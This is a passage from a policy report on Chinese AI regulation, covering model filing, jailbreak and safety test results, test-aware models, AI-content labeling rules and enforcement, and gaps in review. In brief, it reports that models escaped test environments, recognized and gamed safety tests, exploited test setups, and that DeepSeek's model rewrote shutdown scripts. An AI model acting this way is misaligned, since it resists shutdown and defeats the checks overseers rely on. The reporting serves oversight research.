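A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, such as presenting the request as a scene in a novel. Only OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80 against jailbreaks. Every Chinese model family fell short, as did Google's and xAI's. None of these American companies had to satisfy a Chinese regulator.

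These figures are more than a year old, and the headlines of two later updates in *AI Safety in China* are mixed. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes to the tests may explain part of the rise.

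#### DeepSeek with and without its guardrails

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) examines one recent Chinese model more closely. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed the fee in advance, but had no say over the tests or the conclusions. Concordia AI tested the model through an API, with and without guardrails (extra protections around the model), and compared it with its previous version, two other Chinese models (Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

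The model could help users find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help someone fix a failed laboratory experiment or interpret a DNA sequence. Its dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested, including harmful manipulation.

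The model's safeguards had improved substantially since the previous version, but its safety scores still fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their jailbreaks to it. Guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

With guardrails on, DeepSeek's model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but it broke safety rules much more often without the guardrails. Much of the protection therefore came from a layer that people who download the model can leave out. If filing made the weights themselves safer, it evidently did not do enough. But the model might have been even less safe without review, and it is not clear that officials ever examined this version, because DeepSeek has filed far fewer models than it has released.

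The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, got out of a test environment, as models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had done.

#### Models that notice the test

Another problem with these measurements is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes work by Neo Research, a Singapore-based laboratory. Its founders gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu a test, originally from Anthropic, that places a model in a fictional scenario where its goals or continued operation are under threat. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing the test to recognizing it nearly as often as American models. Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 percent on this measure.

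Concordia AI often saw the same thing when it tested whether DeepSeek's model would resist being shut down. That makes the model's 40 percent rate of rewriting shutdown scripts without guardrails hard to interpret. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse because it treats the scenario as a game. In some tests, DeepSeek's model also tended to search for the answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment.

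Officials who review models for filing could run into the same problem. A long series of blunt questions about Taiwan and Tiananmen does not look much like an ordinary conversation, and a capable model could learn to respond more carefully to such a series.

### What "nine of 857" counts

SemiAnalysis found that only nine of 857 Chinese releases had published safety results by launch, but companies may have tested other models without publishing the results.

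The finding comes from an article in SemiAnalysis's newsletter, which Reuters covered on 9 October 2026 and China Economic Review summarized three days later. The firm looked at releases by Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. According to SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), a Russian report on the study, the firm required a published result for a specific version of a model, on a subject such as harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

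| Safety information | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| – available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| – published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| – timing unclear | 6 | 0.7% |
| Some disclosure, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

For results published after launch, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, 93 percent had no published results.

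Of the nine documents available at launch, four described how safely the model behaved, and only three included tests of cyber or biological capabilities. SecurityLab reports that GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of those capabilities. So outsiders could read about such capabilities on launch day for about one release in 300.

The count has three important limits:

- **It measures publication.** Many of the 813 releases may have self-assessments that only the company and the CAC have seen.
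- **It goes back to 2021.** Some of the releases came out before model filing existed, and a minor update counts as much as a company's most powerful model.
- **It covers only Chinese companies.** The 1.1 percent figure does not show how much worse they are than American or European ones.

Still, the count is good evidence that filing has not led to public evidence about dangerous capabilities. The state collects safety reports on hundreds of models, but outside researchers cannot use them to check whether the review works.

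### Other explanations for the results

If researchers found that Chinese models refuse nearly all forbidden political questions but only half of requests for help with weapons, the reason could well be that companies train for whatever the CAC rewards. But at least three other things could produce the same gap.

#### Developers' own choices

Companies under the same filing system get quite different results. In the year before Concordia AI's first report, the risk indices of the DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba) and MiniMax families rose and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry, while the biological risk of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. The filing system cannot explain these differences, because it applies to all four companies. It could still have made all their models somewhat safer, which this comparison would not show.

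Safeguards also vary widely among American companies, even without Chinese-style review. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports tests of AI models for harmful capabilities, found that a single jailbreak attempt in its chemical weapons test succeeded 1.4 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a public contest in November 2026, participants broke GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3 percent of attempts and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4 percent. Nemotron was the easiest to break of the 24 models, so weak safeguards are not unique to Chinese models.

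A company can also change its safety practices while the rules stay the same. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* criticizes DeepSeek for documenting no safety testing before it released the weights of its V3.2 model. A year later, DeepSeek was paying Concordia AI to test V4 Pro for frontier risks. The test standard did not require this, although officials may have encouraged it in private.

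Disclosure varies for similar reasons. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, found that Z.ai and the American company xAI had begun to share more about their risk assessments. Four of nine companies did not answer the survey for the institute's next index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Two were Chinese (Alibaba and DeepSeek), one was American (xAI) and one was French (Mistral).

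#### Open weights

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the strongest American models are mostly closed. If testers run a Chinese model from its weights and an American one through its company's API, they are comparing a model without added guardrails to a service that has them. They could then mistake a gap in safety results for a difference between countries when much of it comes from those guardrails.

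Openness doesn't explain everything, though. In Concordia AI's 2025 results, open-weight models were generally about as safe as closed ones, except in biology, where they did notably worse. That exception is unfortunate for frontier risk because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released.

#### Differences in capability

A weak model can look safe because it gives bad advice. Concordia AI says DeepSeek's model is less capable than the best models in every dangerous area it tested, so fewer successful attacks would not necessarily mean better safeguards.

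The gap between Chinese and American models may also change quickly. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, puts Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind American ones. It also reports that DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6 percent on a virology test on which people averaged 22.6 percent. A Chinese model can therefore be behind the American frontier and still answer virology questions better than most people who might misuse it.

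Greater capability could also make a safer model look worse. Concordia AI found that reasoning models in 2025 were much more capable than other models but about equally safe. If a company replaced an older filed model with a reasoning model, the new model could pose more risk even if review had made it slightly better at refusing.

#### Filing and later compliance

A filing number also doesn't guarantee that a company keeps following the rules. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that police inspected registered AI models and services during 2026 and found problems with how more than 60 percent of the inspected companies obtained, labeled or used training data. More than 200 services also did not comply with a national cybersecurity scheme.

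The police did not say how many companies they inspected, and they may have picked ones they suspected, so the figure doesn't show that most filed services break the rules. But researchers who compare filed and unfiled models should check what the companies actually did, since some filed models may differ little from unfiled ones.

### A comparison that would isolate the effect of filing

The cleanest test would compare the same model before and after review. Kapok could keep copies of both the chatbot it first submitted to Guangdong's internet office and the version that eventually received a filing number. Researchers would ask both versions the same political and dangerous questions. They would also need a similar model that its company updated over the same months without filing, because models often improve for reasons unrelated to review.

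Here are some invented results:

| Requests refused | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, Kapok's filed model | 70% | 97% | +27 points |
| Political, similar unfiled model | 70% | 72% | +2 points |
| Dangerous, Kapok's filed model | 50% | 58% | +8 points |
| Dangerous, similar unfiled model | 50% | 57% | +7 points |

The effect of filing is the change in the filed model minus the change in the unfiled one:

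Effect = (filed after − filed before) − (unfiled after − unfiled before)

In this example, filing adds 25 points to the refusal rate for political requests but only 1 point to the rate for dangerous requests. Kapok's chatbot became safer, but almost all of that improvement would have happened without filing. If the filed model's refusal rate for dangerous requests had instead risen from 50 to 80 percent, filing would have added 23 points, and the idea that political review has wider safety benefits would have much stronger support.

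A 1-point difference would be too small to take seriously, because with 1,000 separate questions behind each percentage, chance alone could move the estimated effect by about 6 points in either direction. One pair of models would also be weak evidence about the others. The CAC now approves more than 60 models a month, so a study of 50 pairs would be feasible if companies had kept their earlier versions.

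The researchers would need some further precautions:

- They should test the bare models as well as the finished services, to separate the effect of training from the effect of filters.
- They should keep the dangerous questions private, so that companies cannot train on them, and give every model the same number of jailbreak attempts.
- They should measure what each model can do once its refusals are out of the way. Otherwise, a model that became weaker could pass for one that became safer.
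- They should include harmful requests that are neither political nor catastrophic, such as how to cheat pensioners. If refusals of these rise too, review is probably teaching a more general caution.

Outsiders can make only rougher comparisons. They could compare a company's public chatbots with models it built only for factories or research. Recorded Future (2025), a security research company, judged that China's rules slow down only developers aiming at products for the public. But companies have good commercial reasons to train a public chatbot more carefully even without a regulator. Outsiders could also compare downloadable versions that a company filed with versions it never filed, although the company may have filed the ones it had already refined most.

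The CAC is in a much better position to find out, because its reviewers already see models both before and after companies correct them. If officials asked the same 1,000 questions about hacking and biology at the first and last submissions, they would soon know how their review affects dangerous answers.

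## How the labeling rules work and how far they are obeyed

Filing takes place before a service launches, and the labeling rules cover what it produces afterwards. In March 2025 the CAC, the industry and police ministries and the broadcasting regulator issued the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (AGORA translation, 2025). The measures took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a national standard, GB 45438-2025, that supplies the technical details. This standard is mandatory, unlike the test standard for filing, which has a "T" in its number to show that it is voluntary.

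According to the CAC, labels should show which content is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* gives two examples of what worried officials. An AI-made picture of a child trapped under rubble spread widely after an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025. A few months earlier, videos with a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, had more than 120 million views. In some, the voice complained about traffic jams and used vulgar insults.

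### One video from generator to repost

Suppose Kapok adds a video generator to its chatbot, and a user called Lin makes a realistic clip of a flooded street in Guangzhou. The clip goes through four stages:

1. **Generation.** Kapok puts a visible notice on the opening frame. It also writes a hidden label into the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored inside a file.
2. **Download.** Kapok makes sure that the file Lin saves contains both labels.
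3. **Upload.** Lin posts the clip on Douyin, ByteDance's short-video platform, and declares that it is AI-generated. Douyin checks the metadata, shows its own notice next to the clip, and adds its name and a reference number to the metadata.
4. **Repost.** Someone else saves the clip and posts it on Weibo, a microblogging platform. This person must declare it too. Weibo repeats the checks and replaces Douyin's entry in the metadata with its own.

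Under the rules, the visible notice is an explicit label and the hidden one is an implicit label. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal either label, or offer others a tool for doing so. Kapok must also describe its labels in its user agreement and submit documents about them when it files its algorithm or carries out a security assessment.

### What people see or hear

The measures require explicit labels where a service could confuse or mislead the public. The standard's examples are broad enough to include chatbots, voice cloning, face swaps and generators of images, music and video. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates the rules for each type of content:

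| Content | Form of the label | Position | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small raised "AI" | Beginning, end or a suitable place in the middle | Clear font and colour |
| Images | Words | Edge or corner | Characters at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken words, or a rhythm | Beginning, end or a suitable place in the middle | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
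| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame; optional later | Same 5% rule; at least two seconds |
| Virtual scenes | Words | Edge or corner of the opening view; optional later | Same 5% rule |

The label text must state that AI generated or synthesized the content, as in "AI生成" ("AI-generated"). On a 1,080-by-1,920-pixel phone video, the characters must be at least 54 pixels tall. The audio rhythm is short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

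A chatbot may display a permanent notice near its answers or elsewhere on the screen instead of labeling each answer. But if users can download, copy or export an answer, the exported file needs its own label. Zhipu's chatbot, for example, began adding a disclaimer to copied text when the rules took effect, according to Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

Viewers can easily miss a two-second notice, and platforms have since become stricter. *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026), a commentary on the state news site China.com.cn, describes new requirements that short-video platforms introduced on 14 June 2026. Creators must choose one of six tags when they post, including "contains AI-generated content". The notice must appear within the first three seconds and measure at least 5 percent of the picture's width. Platforms do not distribute AI videos without a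 proper label, and people who hide the use of AI risk losing reach or their accounts.

#### Files without a visible label

If a film studio asks for AI footage without a visible label, Kapok can supply it, but Kapok's user agreement must first make clear that the studio is responsible for labeling the footage and using it properly. Kapok must keep logs, including who received the file, for at least six months. The studio must declare that the footage is AI-generated and add a visible label before showing it to the public.

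This exception covers only the visible label, so the hidden one should still be in the file. But the studio could accidentally remove it during editing, and a platform would then depend on the studio's honesty.

### What the file contains

The Chinese text of the standard defines seven metadata fields. In Lin's video, they might look like this after she uploads it to Douyin:

| Field | Meaning | Lin's video |
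|---|---|---|
| Label | Whether the content is confirmed (1), possible (2) or suspected (3) AI output | 1 |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the company that generated it | Kapok |
| ProduceID | That company's unique number for the item | K-20417 |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional data with which the generating company protects the content and label | Kapok's digital signature |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform | Douyin |
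| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the item | D-88316 |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional data with which the platform protects the content and label | Empty |

When Kapok first writes the label, it also enters its own name and number in the platform fields. Douyin then replaces these with its own, and Weibo later replaces Douyin's. The file therefore records the original generator and the most recent platform, but not every platform in between.

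Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, explained this choice in a February 2026 article (translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*), writing that a full history would make tracing easier but raise platforms' costs for sending, storing and processing files.

The burden on platforms also explains why digital watermarks are optional. A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. Yu accepts that the industry considers watermarks robust, but says many small and medium-sized platforms lack the technical ability to use them. The CAC also decided not to require hidden labels within text, because they are still technically difficult.

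Companies can protect the metadata by adding a digital signature in the first reserved field. If Kapok signs its label, a platform that can verify the signature will detect changes to the label, but the signature doesn't help if the whole label is removed. In August 2025, TC260 published six practice guidelines covering metadata formats, metadata protection and a framework for detecting AI content, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025).

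### How platforms sort uploads

The clip's copies may reach Weibo in different conditions. Someone may have saved the original file, recorded it from a screen or cut off the corner with the notice. The platform's duty depends on what it finds:

| What Weibo finds | Notice it must show | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden label identifying the clip as AI-generated | The clip is AI-generated | 1 |
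| No hidden label, but the user declares the clip | The clip may be AI-generated | 2 |
| No hidden label or declaration, but a visible label or other signs of AI | Weibo suspects that the clip is AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | None | None |

Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, calls the first three groups confirmed, possible and suspected content. Under this scheme, an honest user can get a vaguer notice than the facts justify. If Lin had made her clip with a foreign tool and declared it, Weibo would only have to say that it might be AI-generated.

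In the last case, viewers see no warning. According to Yu, the system relies on users' declarations and on platforms recognising traces of AI generation. It does not require platforms to detect AI content, because officials took the platforms' technical abilities into account. The China.com.cn commentary describes stricter expectations by June 2026, with platforms building detection models and carefully reviewing suspected AI content.

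App stores have a smaller role. Besides checking filings, they must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if so, check its labeling documents. People's Daily reports that during the 2026 campaign against AI misuse, the app stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo tightened their standards and rechecked apps they had already listed.

### Labeling violations and other offences

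If Lin posts an unlabeled AI video of a dancing cat, she breaks only the labeling rules. If she fakes a video of a particular carmaker's vehicle crashing, she may break laws against spreading rumours or harming a company's reputation, even if she labels it correctly.

Police and market regulators already punish such content offences without relying on the labeling rules. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes 14 police cases, including two in which men used AI to fake car crashes. In a third, a man falsely claimed that a carmaker's real video of a drifting car was AI-generated. Most of the people in these cases received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges. The report does not mention missing labels.

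Impersonation can be illegal even when it is labeled. OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025) concerns accounts that used AI to imitate a well-known businessman and sell products without his permission. Authorities in Quanzhou fined a company 150,000 yuan (about US$21,000) and confiscated its illegal gains.

The labeling measures set no fines of their own. As *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation laws, notes, penalties may come from other laws. The main enforcement actions combine labeling and content offences to different degrees:

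| Date | What authorities did | Main offences |
|---|---|---|
| From April 2025 | Three-month campaign against AI misuse | Mixed; the labeling rules were not yet in force |
| 25 November 2025 | Warned apps, ordered corrections and had apps removed from stores | Labeling |
| Reported February 2026 | Penalized 13,421 accounts and removed over 543,000 items | Missing labels, along with fabricated stories and impersonation |
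| 28 April 2026 (announced) | Acted against three ByteDance products | Labeling |
| Reported May 2026 | Removed over 98,000 accounts | AI content without proper labels |
| Reported September 2026 | Removed over 5.61 million items, and acted against over 49,000 accounts and over 2,400 websites and apps | Mostly other content offences |

According to Inside Privacy, the CAC promised in its plans for 2025 to strengthen labeling, fight false information and regulate AI apps. The resulting campaign began in April, before the new rules took effect, so it could prepare companies to comply but couldn't test whether they did.

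Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* describes the earliest clear case of enforcement after September 2025. Removal from app stores is a serious penalty for a small company because it cuts off new customers.

The action in February 2026 was much larger. TechNode (2026) reports that regulators presented it as a campaign against unlabeled AI content, but the violations also included false stories and people pretending to be public figures. The totals don't show how many of the 13,421 accounts would have been penalized for a missing label alone.

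The figure of 98,000 accounts comes from OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary. It is about twice the number in the September report. The authorities may have counted different campaigns, periods or penalties, so the two totals shouldn't be added or read as a trend.

The September figure of 5.61 million items is very weak evidence of how many files lack a label. It comes from a campaign against AI misuse that was then in its second phase, according to 中新网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The campaign pushed chatbot companies to comply better with the labeling rules, but it mainly targeted harmful content. The CAC's published examples included accounts with swapped faces and voices, and AI characters with sexually explicit pictures or dialogue.

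#### The action against Jianying and Jimeng AI

The action in April 2026 is better evidence about labeling because it concerned the tools that make AI content. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, names three products that the CAC found had not labeled AI content effectively:

- **Jianying**, the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut
- **Maoxiang**, or Catbox, an app for AI characters and stories
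- **Jimeng AI**, or Dreamina, an image and video generator

The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law as well as the rules on generative AI and labeling. Local authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems, issued warnings and penalized the staff responsible. The statement gave no details of the penalties (Chen and Cash, 2026, *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*).

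Neither report explains whether the visible labels, the hidden labels or both were at fault. A missing hidden label would be more serious for the labeling system, because every later platform depends on it to recognize a file as confirmed AI output. The case still shows that the CAC will publicly criticize one of China's most important AI companies over labels. It is weaker evidence about how the CAC would handle a frontier risk, because an order to fix an app harms such a company much less than a delay to its best model would.

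### How well companies comply

Official figures put the amount of labeled content in the hundreds of billions of items. Yu wrote that by early 2026, major AI services had labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content and provided over 1 billion labeled files, while major platforms had added notices to more than 220 million posts and other items. For the first anniversary of the rules, Beijing's internet regulator reported 597 billion items labeled at generation and more than 800 million during distribution, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026). The 68 companies in Beijing had also largely enabled platforms to recognise one another's labels.

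In both sets of figures, AI services labeled roughly 700 items for every item that platforms labeled. Most chatbot answers probably stay in private conversations and never reach a platform, so the gap does not mean that platforms missed the rest.

Calculating a compliance rate also requires the number of AI items that should have had a label but didn't, and neither regulator gave that figure. Yu concluded in February that the main services, including ByteDance's Doubao and Douyin, had largely complied. Less than three months later, inspectors found failures in three other ByteDance products. Both findings can be true, since a company can evidently produce billions of labels while some of its products break the rules.

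The secretariat of TC260 surveyed internet users a month after the rules took effect. It found that 76.4 percent had clearly noticed more labels, and 60 percent thought the labels alerted them effectively and helped them identify AI content. The survey is decent evidence that labels became more common, but it can't measure how many fakes went unlabeled, because people often don't know when they have seen a fake.

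No independent audit of labeling on Chinese platforms appears to be public, but researchers have audited platforms elsewhere. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tested hundreds of synthetic images and videos and found that platforms frequently failed to label them. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) measures what social media platforms label under EU law, with a focus on deepfakes. These audits are reasons for caution about official claims in China, but we can't use them to estimate compliance there because Chinese platforms face different rules and penalties.

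A similar audit in China would be fairly simple. Researchers could make 500 harmless videos with Chinese tools, post them on several platforms and count how many received a notice. If 400 did, the true rate for such videos would probably be between 76 and 84 percent. They would need to test files with intact metadata separately from files without it, because the first test measures whether platforms read the metadata labels and the second whether they can recognise AI content without them.

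### Where labels fail

#### Metadata disappears

A screen recording is a new file, so it lacks the original's metadata. Editing or converting a file can also remove the metadata. If the visible notice survives, the next platform should still classify the video as suspected AI content, but cropping may remove the notice too. Before the rules took effect, a lawyer quoted by Geopolitechs expected the main practical problems to include making labels hard to tamper with and ensuring that different systems could read each other's labels.

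People can also forge metadata. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine video of a car accident could mark it as AI-generated before posting it. The measures forbid this, and a signature would make it harder, but the standard makes signatures optional.

#### Foreign tools use other labels

A company that runs a video generator outside China has little reason to add China's metadata fields if it does not serve Chinese customers, and it may use another system instead. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, says companies such as Google, Meta, Apple and Pinterest use the IPTC field for AI-generated images and videos. It also says there is no globally recognised system for numbering individual pieces of content, so most foreign platforms would not be able to interpret Kapok's reference number.

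A Chinese platform could start reading the foreign field and treat it as a sign that the file is AI-generated. But it would find no label in a file from a tool that doesn't add one, such as a model that someone runs at home. Lin could use such a tool to make her flood video and not declare it.

#### Detectors make mistakes

When labels are missing, platforms have to guess whether content is AI-generated. In August 2026, Indicator checked whether 13 AI companies offered the public tools for detecting such content. It found detectors for six of the companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

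False alarms harm honest users. 京报网's *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026) reports a case at the Beijing Internet Court in which a platform decided that a user's short answer contained undeclared AI content. It hid the answer and barred the user, Xiao Tang, from posting for a day. He said he had written the answer himself, appealed without success and sued.

The platform told the court that software and human reviewers had both identified the text as AI-generated, but refused to explain how, citing trade secrets. The judges accepted that people rarely keep drafts of a short, spontaneous answer. Since the platform controlled the detection tool, the judges expected it to give a reasonable explanation. Because it gave none, they found it in breach of contract and ordered it to restore the answer and delete the violation from its records. The judgment doesn't establish that the detector was wrong.

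Even a good detector produces many such disputes on a large platform. Suppose 100,000 of a million posts are AI-generated, and the detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the human posts. It would flag 90,000 AI posts and 18,000 human ones, so one in six flagged posts would be written by a human.

### What labels contribute to safety

Labels help most when nobody is determined to deceive. Many people who shared the picture of the child in Tibet probably thought it was real, and a clear label could have stopped some of them. Yu also mentions forged evidence in court and refund abuse in online shopping. For instance, a buyer might send a shop an AI-made photo of a broken cup, and the shop could find the hidden label before giving a refund.

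A professional fraudster has good reasons to remove the labels or use a tool that doesn't add them. Labeling at the source still creates some work for criminals and may catch careless ones. But if people get used to seeing notices on AI videos, they may trust an unlabeled fake more than before. The economist Pan Helin told 环球网, a Chinese news site, that AI content will become so realistic that labels alone won't be enough to show what is real, and that detection technology will have to supplement them.

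Labels do very little to reduce frontier risk. If a chatbot explains how to make a virus more contagious, an "AI-generated" label does not make the explanation less useful. An AI agent that breaks into a network may leave nothing to label. Labels record which service produced something, but they don't measure what the service's model can do or prevent anyone from using the model.

After an attack, investigators might use a hidden label to identify the model behind a fake video or a malicious file. They could then ask its developer to suspend the user or fix a safeguard. This would help if the attacker left the metadata in place, but instructions copied from a chat window usually contain no hidden label. Yu says the CAC plans to develop labeling guidelines for AI agents, which might eventually help people tell whether a machine or a person is contacting them.

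The labeling system is also some evidence that the CAC could handle a technical safety requirement. Officials published a draft in September 2024, tested the approach with large platforms and had a shared format in force a year later. This gives some support to people who think the filing system could be extended to frontier risk. However, an inspector can check a label by opening an app and looking at a file, which is far easier than testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

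### Tracing and surveillance

The information that helps investigators find a fraudster could also help them find a government critic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that China's AI rules serve the state's control of content and give individuals little recourse.

The hidden label contains Kapok's name and a unique number, but not Lin's name. Kapok must check its users' real identities under the 2022 deep synthesis provisions, so if it also records which account each number belongs to, it can tell the police who made a particular video. The labeling measures explicitly require a log of recipients only for files without a visible label, but they also direct companies to share label information to help fight illegal and criminal activity, which in China includes some political speech.

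The labeling rules probably give the police only modest extra power, because the police could already trace many people who posted online. On 10 March 2025, before the rules took effect, a man surnamed Xu used an AI app to write a rumour that a top celebrity had lost a fortune gambling abroad. The police ministry announced its findings four days later, and Xu received eight days of detention.

Hidden labels matter more when one person makes a video and another posts it. Suppose Lin makes a satirical clip about Xi Jinping and sends it privately to a friend, who posts it from an anonymous account abroad. The police might have trouble identifying the friend, but the file's metadata could still lead them to Kapok and then to Lin. She would be safer if the metadata had been lost along the way, but that would also make the label useless against a fraudster.

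The Beijing court's judgment gives users some protection when a platform wrongly accuses them of hiding AI content. But it rests on the contract between the user and the platform, so it does not limit what the police can ask an AI company to reveal.

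## Which models and releases the review does not reach

Under Article 2 of the Interim Measures, filing covers only services for the public in mainland China, and research and internal use are exempt. This limit makes sense for political content, which needs an audience to have much effect. But a model that can hack, or help someone design a virus, can do harm before the public gets access to it, or in places where the Measures do not apply.

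The Measures, in AGORA's copy, answer some cases clearly and leave others open. No official guidance seems to settle the open ones.

| Case | Does filing apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training and internal use | No | Article 2 exempts it |
| Products for businesses | Unclear | The Measures cover APIs but do not define "the public" |
| Services sold only abroad | No | Article 2 covers only the mainland public |
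| Publication of open weights | Unclear | The Measures do not mention it |
| Modified version of a filed model | Yes for a new public service; unclear for a developer's own updates | The rules do not say how large a change must be |

### The five cases

#### Training and internal use

Suppose Kapok trains a model to look for flaws in its own servers, and only its engineers use it. Kapok does not have to file, no matter how good the model becomes at hacking.

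If a model writes a forbidden essay during testing, only a few engineers see it and public opinion does not change, but an AI agent can break into other computers while it is still being tested. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A Chinese company could run the same kind of test without filing anything. Laws against hacking would still apply, but mostly after the damage was done.

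#### Products for businesses

Under Article 22, a company that offers generative AI through an API is a provider, so Kapok can't avoid the rules just by selling to other companies. An app that a bookshop builds on Kapok's model for its customers serves the public, so it needs a filing or registration. But if Kapok sells an inspection tool to three factories, it can argue that it has never served the public.

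It is unclear whether an API that any registered business can buy counts as a public service, because the Measures don't specify how many business customers make up "the public". Even a public service must file only if it can influence or mobilize people.

Having few customers limits the political effect of a bad answer but does much less to limit a cyberattack. If Kapok sold a strong hacking model to 50 security firms, one dishonest employee at any of them could misuse it.

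#### Services sold only abroad

Neither Article 2 nor the power to block foreign services covers a Chinese company that serves only users outside China. Kapok could therefore sell a chatbot in Europe without filing it in Guangdong.

The CAC has fairly little reason to care what European pupils read about Tiananmen, but a criminal in Europe could use a Chinese model to attack a hospital in Shanghai, and a virus made abroad could reach China within days.

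#### Publication of open weights

The Measures regulate services that generate content. A company that uploads a model's weights is publishing a file, which other people use to generate content on their own computers. On this reading, publishing weights requires no filing. But Article 22 also covers services provided through "other means", and a regulator could probably read those words broadly enough to include a download.

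Current practice fits the narrower reading better, since DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many more models than they have filed. TC260 has given little guidance. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the committee warned in its 2025 framework that criminals could misuse open models, but it called only vaguely for better assessment.

Some downloaded models go through filing later, because a company that runs one for the Chinese public has to file it. But someone who runs one privately or abroad may never deal with a Chinese reviewer.

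Webster thinks officials are probably right to feel confident that open models will not help dissidents much. Anyone who wants to reach many Chinese people still has to use closely monitored platforms. An attacker who wants to break into a foreign company does not need those platforms.

The CAC can make a company correct its own chatbot, but it cannot make the company correct copies of a model that people have downloaded. Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that once people modify the files and pass them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went.

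#### A modified version of a filed model

Kapok normally needs a new filing if it fine-tunes a filed model and offers the result to the public. The rules are less clear about whether the original developer needs one when it updates its own service, because they don't define an important update. Someone who modifies a downloaded model for private use does not have to file.

Officials can easily check a new version for small political changes by asking it the same questions as before, but its answers may not reveal a new hacking skill. Z.ai (Zhipu) made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, without changing the architecture. In Z.ai's tests, the model's score on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to attack hardened software, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent, an increase that a regulator would have missed by treating GLM-5.3 as a routine update.

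### What Z.ai and Moonshot did voluntarily

#### The delay of GLM-5.3

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety and security controls. Selected security partners got access first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments.

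The delay affected only the release of the weights. Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 through its API and coding subscriptions while the weights were still private. It also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, before those of the main model. By 22 October, anyone could download the main model's weights, according to EconoTimes.

Z.ai presented the release as a way to help defenders. It said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But it acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publication.

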